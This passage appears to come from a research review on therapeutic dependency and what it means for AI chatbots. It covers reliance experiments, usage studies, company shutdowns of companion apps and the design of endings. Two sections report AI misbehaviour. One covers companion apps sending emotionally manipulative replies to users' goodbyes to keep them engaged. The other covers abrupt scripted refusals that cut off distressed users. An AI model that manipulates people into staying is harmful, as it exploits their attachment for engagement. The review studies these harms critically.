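More dependent patients also tended to have worse depression, though the link was weak. In the main analysis, only the subscale for lack of perceived alternatives had a statistically significant link with depression. Each extra point on that subscale went with 0.44 more points of depression, so patients with the highest possible score would be only about 2.6 points more depressed than those with the lowest. The average depression score at the start of treatment was 14.4. The other two subscales were significant only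 in analyses that used a different sample, such as one that added 75 patients from an earlier round of the study.

Glanert and colleagues related dependency to symptoms over the same weeks, so their model doesn't show that a patient who is very dependent in week 2 will be more depressed in week 8. They suggest that dependency may predict a worse outcome, but their results fit equally well with people needing their therapist less as they recover.

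The programme used two therapies that treat the relationship between therapist and patient very differently. In the Cognitive Behavioral Analysis System of Psychotherapy (CBASP), therapists openly tell patients how their behaviour makes the therapist feel. Metacognitive therapy keeps more distance and works on worry and rumination. If an intense relationship caused dependence, the CBASP patients should have scored higher on dependence, but the researchers found no difference. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the groups were small and clinicians had matched patients to therapies.

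*Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program* (Herzog, Häusler and colleagues, 2021) reports a less reassuring result. The researchers questioned 52 people with chronic depression 6 to 12 months after a 12-week hospital stay. About 45 percent reported some dependence on their therapist, such as finding it harder to make important decisions alone. Clinicians were less likely to rate the more dependent patients as still doing well six months after discharge, but dependence did not clearly predict the patients' own ratings at that point.

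These patients were judging their treatment in retrospect, and those who had relapsed by then might well remember it more negatively and conclude that they had depended on it too much. About four in five had also gone on to outpatient therapy, so the study provides little evidence about how dependent patients manage without a therapist.

### Can dependence be useful?

Michael Berk and Gordon Parker argued in a 2009 article, which Geurtzen and colleagues quote, that therapy needs some dependence to work. But they also argued that dependence can undermine a client's sense of mastery and may grow as therapy goes on.

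The argument that dependence can be useful starts from the psychiatrist John Bowlby's attachment theory. Bowlby thought that people of any age explore more confidently when they have someone safe to return to. A good therapist becomes that person for a frightened client. Because the client relies on the therapist, she takes suggestions seriously and tries things she would otherwise refuse. Ruth would hardly have driven through that first junction if she had doubted her therapist's judgment. Once a client has her own successes to rely on, she needs the therapist less.

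If this is right, a therapist who discouraged all reliance from the first session could make treatment less effective. The better working relationships in the Dutch study and the fall in dependency in Lübeck both fit this argument. A second study by Geurtzen and colleagues, which Glanert and colleagues summarise, found no link between dependency and outcome, but more dependent clients again had better relationships with their therapists. The clients were students in clinical training, though, and their dependency averaged only about 2 out of 7, so there was little dependence to study.

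The argument against dependence is that a client who takes every decision to her therapist gets no practice in making decisions. She may improve while the sessions last and then find that she can't manage without them. This can happen even when the working relationship is good, because clients may well be happiest with a therapist who decides things for them.

The data fit both views, because very unwell people lean on their helpers more, and as they recover, their symptoms and their dependence fall together, whether the dependence helped, did harm or made no difference. The Lübeck researchers started measuring in week 2, so they would have missed any rise in dependence before then. Someone planning an ending most needs to know how dependence during treatment relates to how people are doing months after all help has stopped, and none of these studies measured both in the same people.

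Researchers couldn't ethically assign clients to be dependent, but they could randomly vary something that should affect dependence. They might let half the clients message their therapist whenever they liked and give the other half the same number of minutes at fixed times. If the first group became more dependent and then did worse six months after the last session, that would be good evidence of harm.

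### A month with a warmer chatbot

Researchers can run experiments of this kind with chatbots because they control how the chatbot behaves. The largest is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

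The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a Meta language model much smaller than the leading ones. The researchers altered it with a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal calculations. Adding the vector made the chatbot friendlier, more personal and more inclined to talk as though it had feelings, while subtracting it made the chatbot cool and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths of the vector and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. They also gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

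At the end of each week, participants rated statements about the chatbot from 0 to 100. They answered questions about seeking AI companionship at the end of the month. The table shows how much higher the average was with a warm chatbot than with a cool one, and with personal topics than with politics.

| Measure | Warm instead of cool | Personal topics instead of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
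| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Reliance depended much more on the topic than on the chatbot's manner, so making a chatbot less friendly would probably not be enough alone to stop people from relying on it for personal problems. The gap between topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Memory made little difference to attachment, at least within a month.

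A warm chatbot also made people 6 points sadder that the week's conversations were over. This sadness grew over the month even though the warm chatbot became less appealing. People found it 11 points more engaging than the cool one in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the strongest setting put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the setting with the greatest effect.

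Kirk and colleagues looked for a pattern known from addiction research, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. They found it in 23 percent of participants, whose sadness at the end of the week rose while their liking for the chatbot fell. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal topics, one more showed it for every 11 people.

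The researchers call this a sign of dependency forming, which is a strong term for two trends in questionnaire answers. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Clients often feel a loss when therapy ends too, and that alone doesn't show that therapy harmed them. The reliance score also includes having used information from the AI, which may only mean that the information was good.

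The effects on health were small or absent. After a month, people with warm and cool chatbots did not differ detectably in emotional health or in loneliness and social contact. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics, but they were no worse off than people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot just once, a month earlier. The researchers therefore suspect a missed benefit rather than direct harm, although they hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random.

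This is good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can increase attachment, and that a month of it brings no obvious benefit. It can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better or worse than not having one, because everyone in the month-long trial had one. In a smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. That is a reason to doubt that companion chatbots are addictive by nature, but having a habit is different from feeling that nothing else could help.

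### Do lonely people seek out chatbots, or do chatbots make people lonely?

People in these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. People who choose an AI companion may already be lonelier, so a survey that finds them lonely doesn't show that the companion caused it. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn raise both possibilities in the title of their 2026 article in *Psychological Science*, "How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?"

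*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because people have less contact with other humans. This resembles Geurtzen's idea about clients and their friends, except that a chatbot can take up far more of the day than a weekly session does. However, this is not experimental evidence, and people whose friendships are fading for other reasons might also turn to a chatbot more.

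Users' own accounts fit both explanations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found emotional dependence alongside harm to the user 25 times, often when someone had got used to the AI's affection and its behaviour then changed. One participant was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". She might have meant that the chatbot had isolated her, or that she had turned to it because she was already isolated.

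Such accounts don't show how common dependence is. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, sorted 176 Reddit posts under addiction, dependency and the displacement of relationships, but they collected their posts from two forums about the dangers of AI, one called ChatbotAddiction.

### Dependence in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common dependence is. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work for Anthropic, had a language model read and rate the conversations to protect users' privacy.

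They mainly studied what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some form of disempowerment.

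The researchers also rated three things that come close to care dependency:

- **Authority projection:** the user places the AI's judgment above their own.
- **Attachment:** the user has a strong emotional bond with the AI, for example as a partner or a substitute therapist.
- **Reliance and dependency:** the user has trouble functioning without the AI, or is distressed when it isn't available.

To study reliance more closely, the researchers examined 3,850 conversations rated moderate or severe. If those were all the conversations with such ratings, the rate would be roughly 1 in 400. In the most serious ones, people asked whether to shower or eat first, worried about reaching their message limit, and dismissed their families or years of therapy as useless. Most users in this group had some human support but felt it had gaps. About a quarter had no support left or had rejected the support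 they had.

More reliant users were also more at risk of disempowerment. But a language model made both ratings from the same transcript, so a single dramatic message could have raised both. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers saw each conversation on its own. Someone who writes that she can't get through the day without the AI may be fine a few days later. Another user may ask it about every decision for a year, in short, sensible conversations that never look alarming. A therapist who saw the second user every week would probably notice the pattern.

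Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when people had acted on the AI's advice and then said they regretted it. So people may be satisfied with a chatbot that is steering them until something goes wrong, which makes user ratings a poor warning of dependence.

### What can people do once the AI is gone?

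A person's feelings about a helper don't show whether she could manage without one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested this with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a set of problems with help from GPT-5, an OpenAI model that already had the answers, while others had no help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer cost them money.

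| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the AI did worse when working alone every time. They also skipped more problems, though in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

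The second experiment gives the most trustworthy result for fractions. In the first, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI help could pass that test without knowing how to do fractions. The second experiment fixed this with a pretest without AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who had never had the AI. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but they had chosen how to use the AI, and people who ask for hints may care more about learning. Liu and colleagues cite a more direct test by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues,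 who gave high school students GPT-4 for maths practice. The students did worse afterwards without it, but a version that guided them instead of giving answers reduced the harm.

The experiments don't show that the AI damaged skills people already had. Everyone else spent those ten minutes practising fractions, so the AI group may just have missed the practice. Missing practice matters more for someone like Ruth, whose whole treatment consists of practice, than for someone who never needs fractions. The researchers also tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, so the effect might disappear by the next day or build up over months of use.

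### Which parts of care dependency carry over to a chatbot?

No chatbot study here used the Care Dependency Questionnaire, but two of them measured something close to parts of it.

| Subscale | Closest measure in a chatbot study | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Submissive dependency | Users who place the AI's judgment above their own (Sharma and colleagues) | A language model rates one conversation, and the user isn't asked |
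| Need for contact | Sadness that the week's conversations are over (Kirk and colleagues) | One statement instead of four |
| Lack of perceived alternatives | Users who dismiss therapy, family or friends (Sharma and colleagues) | Counts only what users happen to mention |

Submissive dependency carries over most easily to AI assistants. One of the original statements is that the therapist knows better than the client what is good for her, and some of Claude's users told it almost exactly that. Another statement, about considering what the therapist *would* advise, applies less well. Between sessions, a client has to work that out for herself, which is a step towards doing without the therapist, but someone with a chatbot on her phone can just ask it.

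The "Need for contact" statements don't suit chatbot users as written, because three of the four are about the end of treatment and chatbot users have no last session. Kirk and colleagues could ask about sadness at the end only because their study had a set end. For everyday users, the nearest equivalent would be a question about losing access, and their answers might change a lot once they had lost it.

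Lack of perceived alternatives is the most important of the three to measure. It makes up half the questionnaire, and it had the clearest link to worse depression in Lübeck. It also needs little rewording for chatbots, with items such as "Only this chatbot can help me with my problems." Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness and social contact, but these are not the same thing, because a person can have plenty of friends and still feel that none of them could help. What counts as an alternative is less obvious with a chatbot. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companion. Some people may therefore depend more on having a chatbot than on any particular one, and would answer "no" if asked whether only the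 brand they use can help them.

The questionnaire also omits how well someone does alone, which Liu and colleagues measured. Ruth with chatbot A, the version that calms her every morning, might disagree with all 18 statements even though she would be stuck at home if her phone battery died. She makes her own decisions, has a sister she could call and has never had to think about the chatbot ending.

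## What happens when chatbot support ends without preparation?

Suppose Ruth uses chatbot A to calm herself every morning, and the company behind it closes. The next day she has to drive to work without it. She has no plan for bad days, and nobody has asked her what she can now do by herself or told her whom else to call. A therapist whose clinic was closing would have a duty to try to prepare her, even though the ending was forced.

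Chatbot support can also end, in a sense, while the chatbot is still running. Discontinuation means the loss or marked change of a chatbot that a person had come to rely on, whoever caused it. This includes an update that makes a warm chatbot cold and a user's own decision to delete the app.

### How chatbots have ended so far

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. For each case, it records whether the company gave users adequate notice and whether it offered practical help, such as a way to save old conversations, a refund or a farewell.

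| What users lost | Events | Example | No adequate notice | No practical help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot, character or model itself | 11 | Soulmate's closure | 6 | 8 |
| Its familiar behaviour, after a model change | 4 | Character.AI's PipSqueak 2 update | 3 | 3 |
| A feature | 1 | Replika's erotic role-play | 1 | 1 |
| Some of their time, messages or history | 7 | Chai's 14-day limit on visible history | 4 | 5 |
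| Some kinds of conversation | 5 | Character.AI's limits on romance for teenagers | 5 | 4 |
| One way of reaching it | 2 | SpicyChat's iOS app | 1 | 1 |

Companies failed to give adequate notice in 20 of the 30 cases and offered no practical help in 22. Safety or legal pressure led to half of the cases, and money or business strategy led to 11. The list probably makes companies look worse than they are, because the researchers counted most kinds of change only if users had objected publicly.

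Even when companies gave notice, it was often short. The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead, which would leave time for one more session in weekly therapy. Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 of its users around that time. Most described a complex emotional loss, often as a death, and tried to rebuild their companion on another platform.

Embodied made Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten. When a funding round collapsed, the company warned families that it was closing and introduced OpenMoxie, a project meant to keep the robot's basic functions working. Researchers still found that the closure placed a heavy emotional and technical burden on families.

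In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed users' access to GPT-4o, an older model in ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost a friend.

Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, first limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day. In October 2025, it announced that it would bar them from open-ended chat by late November. A year later the company was bankrupt. Before the auction of its assets, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale of the minors' chats.

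*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform, including its brand, apps and AI models. The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, said the platform would keep running and the new owner was committed to its safety standards. Users could still lose a familiar companion if the new owner changed the models.

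### How do users react?

Do and colleagues measured reactions by analysing 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of the events, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. They used text classifiers to identify whether each post expressed anxiety, stress, loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. They also tracked three unrelated forums to account for changes that had nothing to do with the chatbots.

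After an average event, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10 percent, stress by 6 percent and suicidal thoughts by 11.5 percent. If 2 posts in 100 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2 in 100 would afterwards. The plausible range for the change in suicidal thoughts includes a small fall.

The rise in suicidal expression was larger, by 46 percent in odds, when the event removed something the relationship depended on, such as the companion itself or its memory. Loneliness rose more, by 49 percent, when the company offered no practical help. Several of these differences shrank over the next two weeks.

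These figures describe what people post on forums, not their health. The classifiers recognise words and phrases, so a user who writes that her companion has died may raise a score without being at risk. People who post about a chatbot are also probably more attached to it than most of its users.

Users' attachment to a chatbot seems to affect how they react when it changes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* compares Reddit posts about two updates, Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both caused a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion's whole personality had gone. For both apps, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by users who saw the chatbot as someone they were attached to. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology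 they were asked about, though less than a pet.

People who mourn a chatbot may get little sympathy. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) calls this disenfranchised grief, meaning grief that others don't accept as legitimate. It argues that losing an artificial companion has no equivalent in human life, because the loss comes without warning, without a gradual loss of contact, and to every user at once. The claim about warnings is too strong, since a third of the companies in Do's list gave adequate notice, but the loss does usually come to everyone at once. A therapist can time Ruth's last session to suit her progress, while a chatbot's closure date is the same for users in their first week and users who could have managed alone long before.

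Losing access isn't always bad for people, though. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses 318 posts by self-described teenagers about relying too much on Character.AI. Some had cut down after realising that it was harming them or after getting back into offline life, and others had cut down or left because new restrictions made the app frustrating. The posts were found by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so these teenagers were not typical users.

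### Do people cope better when they choose the ending?

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied endings in five Reddit communities about AI companions. They collected 830,448 posts and had 307,717 left after removing deleted and empty ones. In a random sample of 500, they judged 50 (10 percent) to be about an ending.

The researchers then had a language model search the remaining posts, and it picked out 86,551. That is 28 percent of the total, far more than the 10 percent in the sample, so many are probably about something else. At 10 percent, the true number would be nearer 31,000. This matters little for the main findings, which come from about 800 posts that the researchers analysed by hand.

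Users often thought of the companion as separate from the company that ran it. After an update, many believed their companion was still intact but trapped behind the new safety filters. They pasted in old conversations, looked for ways around the filters or tried to move the companion's "essence" to another service. One user kept reloading archived conversations despite knowing it wouldn't work, and wrote, "I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

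Users who believed the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over. Poonsiriwong and colleagues use Pauline Boss's idea of *ambiguous loss* to explain the contrast with other users. In an ambiguous loss, someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone, so the people left behind can't start to grieve. If they're right, some users could take longer to accept the loss of an old model when a company hints that it might bring the model back than when it gives a firm end date.

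People who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure. They asked for less help and wrote about the relationship as finished. One person had realised, while talking to a companion, that they were transgender, and had gained the confidence to come out. Leaving hurt, but they wanted to live that life offline. Another did not let themselves send a last message or look for a replacement character, and relied on other people to get through it.

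Choosing the ending may not have caused the closure. Someone who decides to leave is probably readier to leave, just as clients who agree to end therapy have often already improved. Posts about endings that users chose were also less common, and each showed only how the person was doing at one moment. The paper's summary table also contradicts its text by listing repeated attempts to fix the loss as the usual response to these endings.

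### Was the ending planned, and did anyone tell the user?

Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, approach the problem from mental health care. They sort the endings of AI support by whether the developer planned them and whether users had time to prepare:

| | Users told in advance | Users not told |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | A scheduled end date, with tapering | A safety update that changes the chatbot without warning |
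| **Not planned** | A shutdown after a security incident, with brief notice | A server failure or sudden insolvency |

In any of the four, users may lose the chatbot completely or be left with what Kelly and colleagues call "zombie AI", which still answers but with a different personality.

Users can be told that a chatbot is ending without being prepared for it, but the table combines the two. Soulmate's users knew the end date but had nothing to help them with it. Do and colleagues rate notice and practical help separately, which describes such cases better.

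Kelly and colleagues see several parallels with therapy. People can feel attached to a chatbot, and clients can grieve when therapy ends, even if it has gone well. They recommend that developers of mental health chatbots follow the psychologists' ethics code by discussing the ending early, tracking progress towards agreed goals and suggesting other sources of help before support ends. They recognise that telling users at the start that a chatbot is temporary might deter some. But fewer clients drop out of time-limited therapy than open-ended therapy, so a known end date may also encourage people to work harder.

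Kelly and colleagues also list differences between ending therapy and closing a chatbot. Therapists negotiate the ending with their clients, have professional duties to them and have feelings about them. A company usually closes a chatbot for its own reasons, and the chatbot doesn't miss its users. Many people also use a chatbot because they can't get a therapist, so a plan that relies on a therapist to take over would fail them. The researchers therefore want safeguards that can work automatically, with extra human help for high-risk users where it is available.

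### Did people relapse when Woebot stopped?

Kelly and colleagues cite a trial of Woebot, a scripted chatbot that taught CBT skills, as evidence that stopping a chatbot can bring symptoms back. They write that depression returned in some users after the trial ended abruptly, but the trial does not support this.

In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks of the chatbot Woebot or to an ebook about depression. They measured symptoms at the start and again two to three weeks later, when the average score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire was 11.1 with Woebot and 13.7 with the ebook. They state that they had no follow-up data and couldn't tell whether the gains lasted.

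Relapse after losing a chatbot is still plausible, since patients in the Madison programme went back to hospital more when their support stopped. To show it, a study would need to measure outcomes some months after people lost access and compare them with those of a group that kept the chatbot.

### Does a warning soften the loss?

One small experiment suggests that people feel more loss when a chatbot stops without warning. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people talk to an AI companion, which then either stopped suddenly or gave notice first. The largest difference was in sadness. The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss scores that other measured factors didn't explain.

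The warning most helped people who felt a stronger personal bond with the companion. It reduced their sense of loss by about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 for the others. These effects are very large, but they are probably exaggerated because each subgroup had so few people. The experiment also ended an interaction that researchers had set up, whereas a Soulmate user might have lost years of conversations.

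Do and colleagues found that distress in the first reactions on Reddit rose about as much when companies had given adequate notice as when they hadn't. The only difference came later, when signs of depression grew by about 1.4 percent a day more after poorly announced changes, though this could be due to chance.

The two results may not conflict. Kim and colleagues tested a warning that people received during the interaction itself, while a company's announcement may reach only some users or leave them with a week to worry. Do and colleagues used a single start date for each event, so they couldn't separate distress at the news from distress at the loss. A warning is easy to give, and Kim and colleagues found no commercial downside to it in the short term. But practical help has slightly better support in the Reddit data, where its absence was associated with more loneliness.

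### What would a better ending look like?

Kelly and colleagues suggest a chatbot that starts with a lot of structure and gradually hands more of the work to the user. It would send repeated reminders as the end date approaches and help the user find other support. If there is no time to taper, it should at least explain why it is stopping, review the user's progress and let her download a summary. Ruth's summary would include the skills she had practised, her early warning signs and what to do about them, much like the relapse-prevention plan a CBT therapist would have written with her. In a bankruptcy, the summary would help only if she had already downloaded it, so the developer would need to offer it during ordinary use.

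Poonsiriwong and colleagues design endings for companions that aren't shutting down. Their four principles are clear closure, moving on after a loss, role-play as practice for real conversations, and guiding users towards other people. In their mock-ups, the companion is a small cloud, which users can expect to disappear eventually. After a shy user contacts a friend, the app invites her to consider ending her time with the companion. It shows her what she has achieved with other people, then lets her write a message to a real person straight away.

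This resembles the first step of a handover, but in Critical Time Intervention the worker stays for months to see whether the new support holds. The mock-ups include nothing similar. If the friend doesn't reply, the user may have lost her companion without finding anyone to replace it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that some users have no accepting community to move to. Nobody has tested the designs yet, and Kelly and colleagues have not validated their model either. They think continued access may sometimes be better than even the best-planned ending.

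When a company can't avoid a change, Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that it run the old and new models side by side for a while, let users export their conversations in an open format, and assess the psychological effects of an update before releasing it. These measures don't require anyone to decide that a user should leave.

### When an app answers a goodbye

Most endings with a chatbot are much smaller, such as when someone types "Good night, I'm off to dinner with my sister", expecting to close the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues report that users often say goodbye before leaving, and that more than a third of the examined replies to these goodbyes from leading companion apps were emotionally manipulative.

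In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something she would miss. In others, it suggested that it would suffer, pressed her for an answer or acted as though she needed permission to go. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), an interview with De Freitas about the research, explains that a goodbye shows a user is about to leave, which tempts companies that earn money from engagement to delay her.

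In experiments, the tactics kept people talking after they had said goodbye, out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Curiosity was less likely to keep people talking if they recognised the manipulation. A company that looked only at how long users stayed could mistake their anger for interest.

These replies also hinder someone who is trying to cut down, just when she is practising doing without the chatbot. Coaches must not press a departing client to stay for a closing session, and a companion app could follow the same rule by answering "Enjoy dinner" and adding nothing more. Namvarpour and colleagues make ease of exit one of the four parts of their design framework for teenagers' chatbots.

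### When a safety refusal cuts someone off

Sometimes a chatbot ends a conversation that the user wants to continue. For example, a user who has been describing a trauma for half an hour may mention self-harm and suddenly get a scripted refusal with a helpline number. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the resulting distress "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm". They argue that the user may feel rejected or ashamed when she most needs help, and may be less willing to ask for it again, even from people.

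About a million ChatGPT users a week could be affected. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025. Nobody knows how many of these people meet a refusal, or how many of those are harmed. Their paper is a viewpoint, and its main example is one anonymous post on the Chinese platform RedNote, from a user interrupted by a safety warning.

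Ni and Yang would keep chatbots' safety rules, but they propose that a chatbot explain its limits before a crisis arises and, when one does, slow the conversation down instead of stopping it. The chatbot would acknowledge the person's distress, say plainly which rule applies, and make clear that the limit comes from its design and not from anything she did. Then it would offer at least two safe options, such as a calming exercise or help writing to someone she trusts, and plan the next step with her.

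A careful therapist does much of this when handing over a client in crisis. But in the last stage of the script, the chatbot invites the user to come back and keep building on what they have done. Someone with no other support may need that invitation, though it could also draw them back to the chatbot before they have contacted anyone else.

OpenAI has tried a gentler alternative to refusal, in which ChatGPT passes some sensitive conversations to a different model. According to Do and colleagues, some users complained that this interrupted established conversations and replaced the model they preferred. Keeping the conversation going may therefore not be enough if the user feels that someone else has taken over. A developer could compare a scripted refusal, a change of model and Ni and Yang's slower version by asking users the next day how they were and whether they had contacted anyone.

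## What does a chatbot lose by having no fixed treatment episode?

Ruth's therapy has an intake, agreed goals, a working phase and a planned ending. If she instead opens a general-purpose chatbot after a bad drive, she just starts typing, and she may do the same every morning for two years. Poonsiriwong and colleagues observe that companion platforms treat the relationship as indefinite by default, without deliberate thought about endings.

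A general chatbot usually lacks the other parts of a treatment episode as well as the ending. Some are missing because developers haven't built them, and others depend on things that software doesn't have, such as a full calendar or a professional licence.

| Part of an episode | What it does for Ruth | What a general chatbot has instead | Could a developer add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at intake | Lets her see later how far she has come | Old conversations, if it keeps them | Yes |
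| Agreed problem | Tells her when the work is done | Whatever she types that day | Yes, if she wants one |
| Limited contact | Makes her practise alone between sessions | An answer at any hour | Partly |
| Known end | Gives her a reason to start now | No end date | Partly |
| Last review | Goes over her gains and her plan for bad days | A conversation that stops | Yes |
| Handover | Gets someone else to take over | Advice to contact someone | Partly, since someone else has to agree |
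| Follow-up | Catches a relapse early | Nothing, or a notification inviting her back | Yes |
| Answerable professional | Has a duty to act if she gets worse | A company with terms of service | Only by employing people |

### The parts a developer could build

Saved conversations are a poor baseline. Ruth writes mostly on bad mornings, so hers would make her look worse than she was. A short questionnaire given in the first week and repeated at set times would avoid this.

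Agreeing on a problem is harder because the same chatbot also helps her with recipes and tax forms, and she may never have decided to start treatment. But if she has mentioned the motorway three times, the chatbot could ask whether she wants to work towards a goal. For the last review, it could use a full transcript, which most therapists don't have.

A chatbot could follow up with just a scheduled message. However, a company that earns money from engagement has its own reason to send one, and a friendly "How's the driving?" might draw someone who was managing well back to the chatbot. A questionnaire that doesn't open a conversation would be less likely to do this.

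### The parts that depend on scarcity or on people

Ruth's therapist sees her on Thursdays because other clients have the other hours, so Ruth has to drive alone all week. A developer can cap the number of messages, but Ruth would know that the company could lift the cap and that a rival's chatbot would answer. Constant availability also comforts someone who is awake and frightened at 3 a.m. Limiting contact would give Ruth more practice but take away some of that comfort.

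An end date has a similar problem, in that it may do little for slower kinds of change. De Geest and Meganck describe a study in which psychodynamic therapists with only eight sessions pushed steadily harder for change over the last four, while those with sixteen built up more gradually. A Dutch trial by Dekker and colleagues also found faster relief from depression with eight sessions than with sixteen. But by the end of treatment, only 18 percent of the eight-session group had improved in how they got on with other people, compared with 40 percent of the sixteen-session group. About 43 percent of patients in both groups wanted more sessions.

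Both studies compared one limit with another, so they can't show how a limit compares with open-ended help. A deadline puts pressure on a client only if she believes it is real. If Ruth can start a new conversation the day after her chatbot programme ends, she has less reason to treat the last day as a deadline than she would with a therapist's last appointment.

A handover needs a second person. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) follows Pan's own use of ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years. During one attack, ChatGPT advised him to seek urgent care, but his records show that he took his prescribed sedative and didn't go to an emergency department. During another, he called the emergency services himself and a roommate went with him to hospital. A chatbot can recommend help and draft a message to a doctor, but it can't travel with a user or make anyone accept them as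 a patient.

A chatbot also cannot take professional responsibility. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes a trial in which about a hundred people had access to the therapy chatbot Therabot. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Pan and his co-authors point out that with a general chatbot, there may be no professional responsible for receiving the user's next message.

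### Companions with no natural endpoint

The fullest analysis of the missing ending, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), is about companions rather than therapy. It defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, so a general assistant counts if someone uses it that way. Knox, Bradford and colleagues treat the absence of natural endpoints as a trait of these systems, and diagram its possible causes and the harms it might lead to.

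They propose five causes:

- **Digital nature:** software doesn't age or die.
- **Commercial incentives:** companies want to keep their users.
- **Short design cycles:** developers may release a companion before anyone has tested the later stages of a relationship with it.
- **Serving immediate wishes:** users may want a companion that never leaves, even if they would also like to avoid what that does to them. Knox and colleagues compare this to giving a cigarette to someone who craves one but wants to quit.
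- **Lack of norms:** no accepted rule says that a companion should have a way to end.

The first proposed harm is that a user may struggle to reach emotional closure. She may also feel obliged to look after the companion, which reduces her freedom to decide how to live. If she keeps spending time and money on it, she may see less of other people and feel worse.

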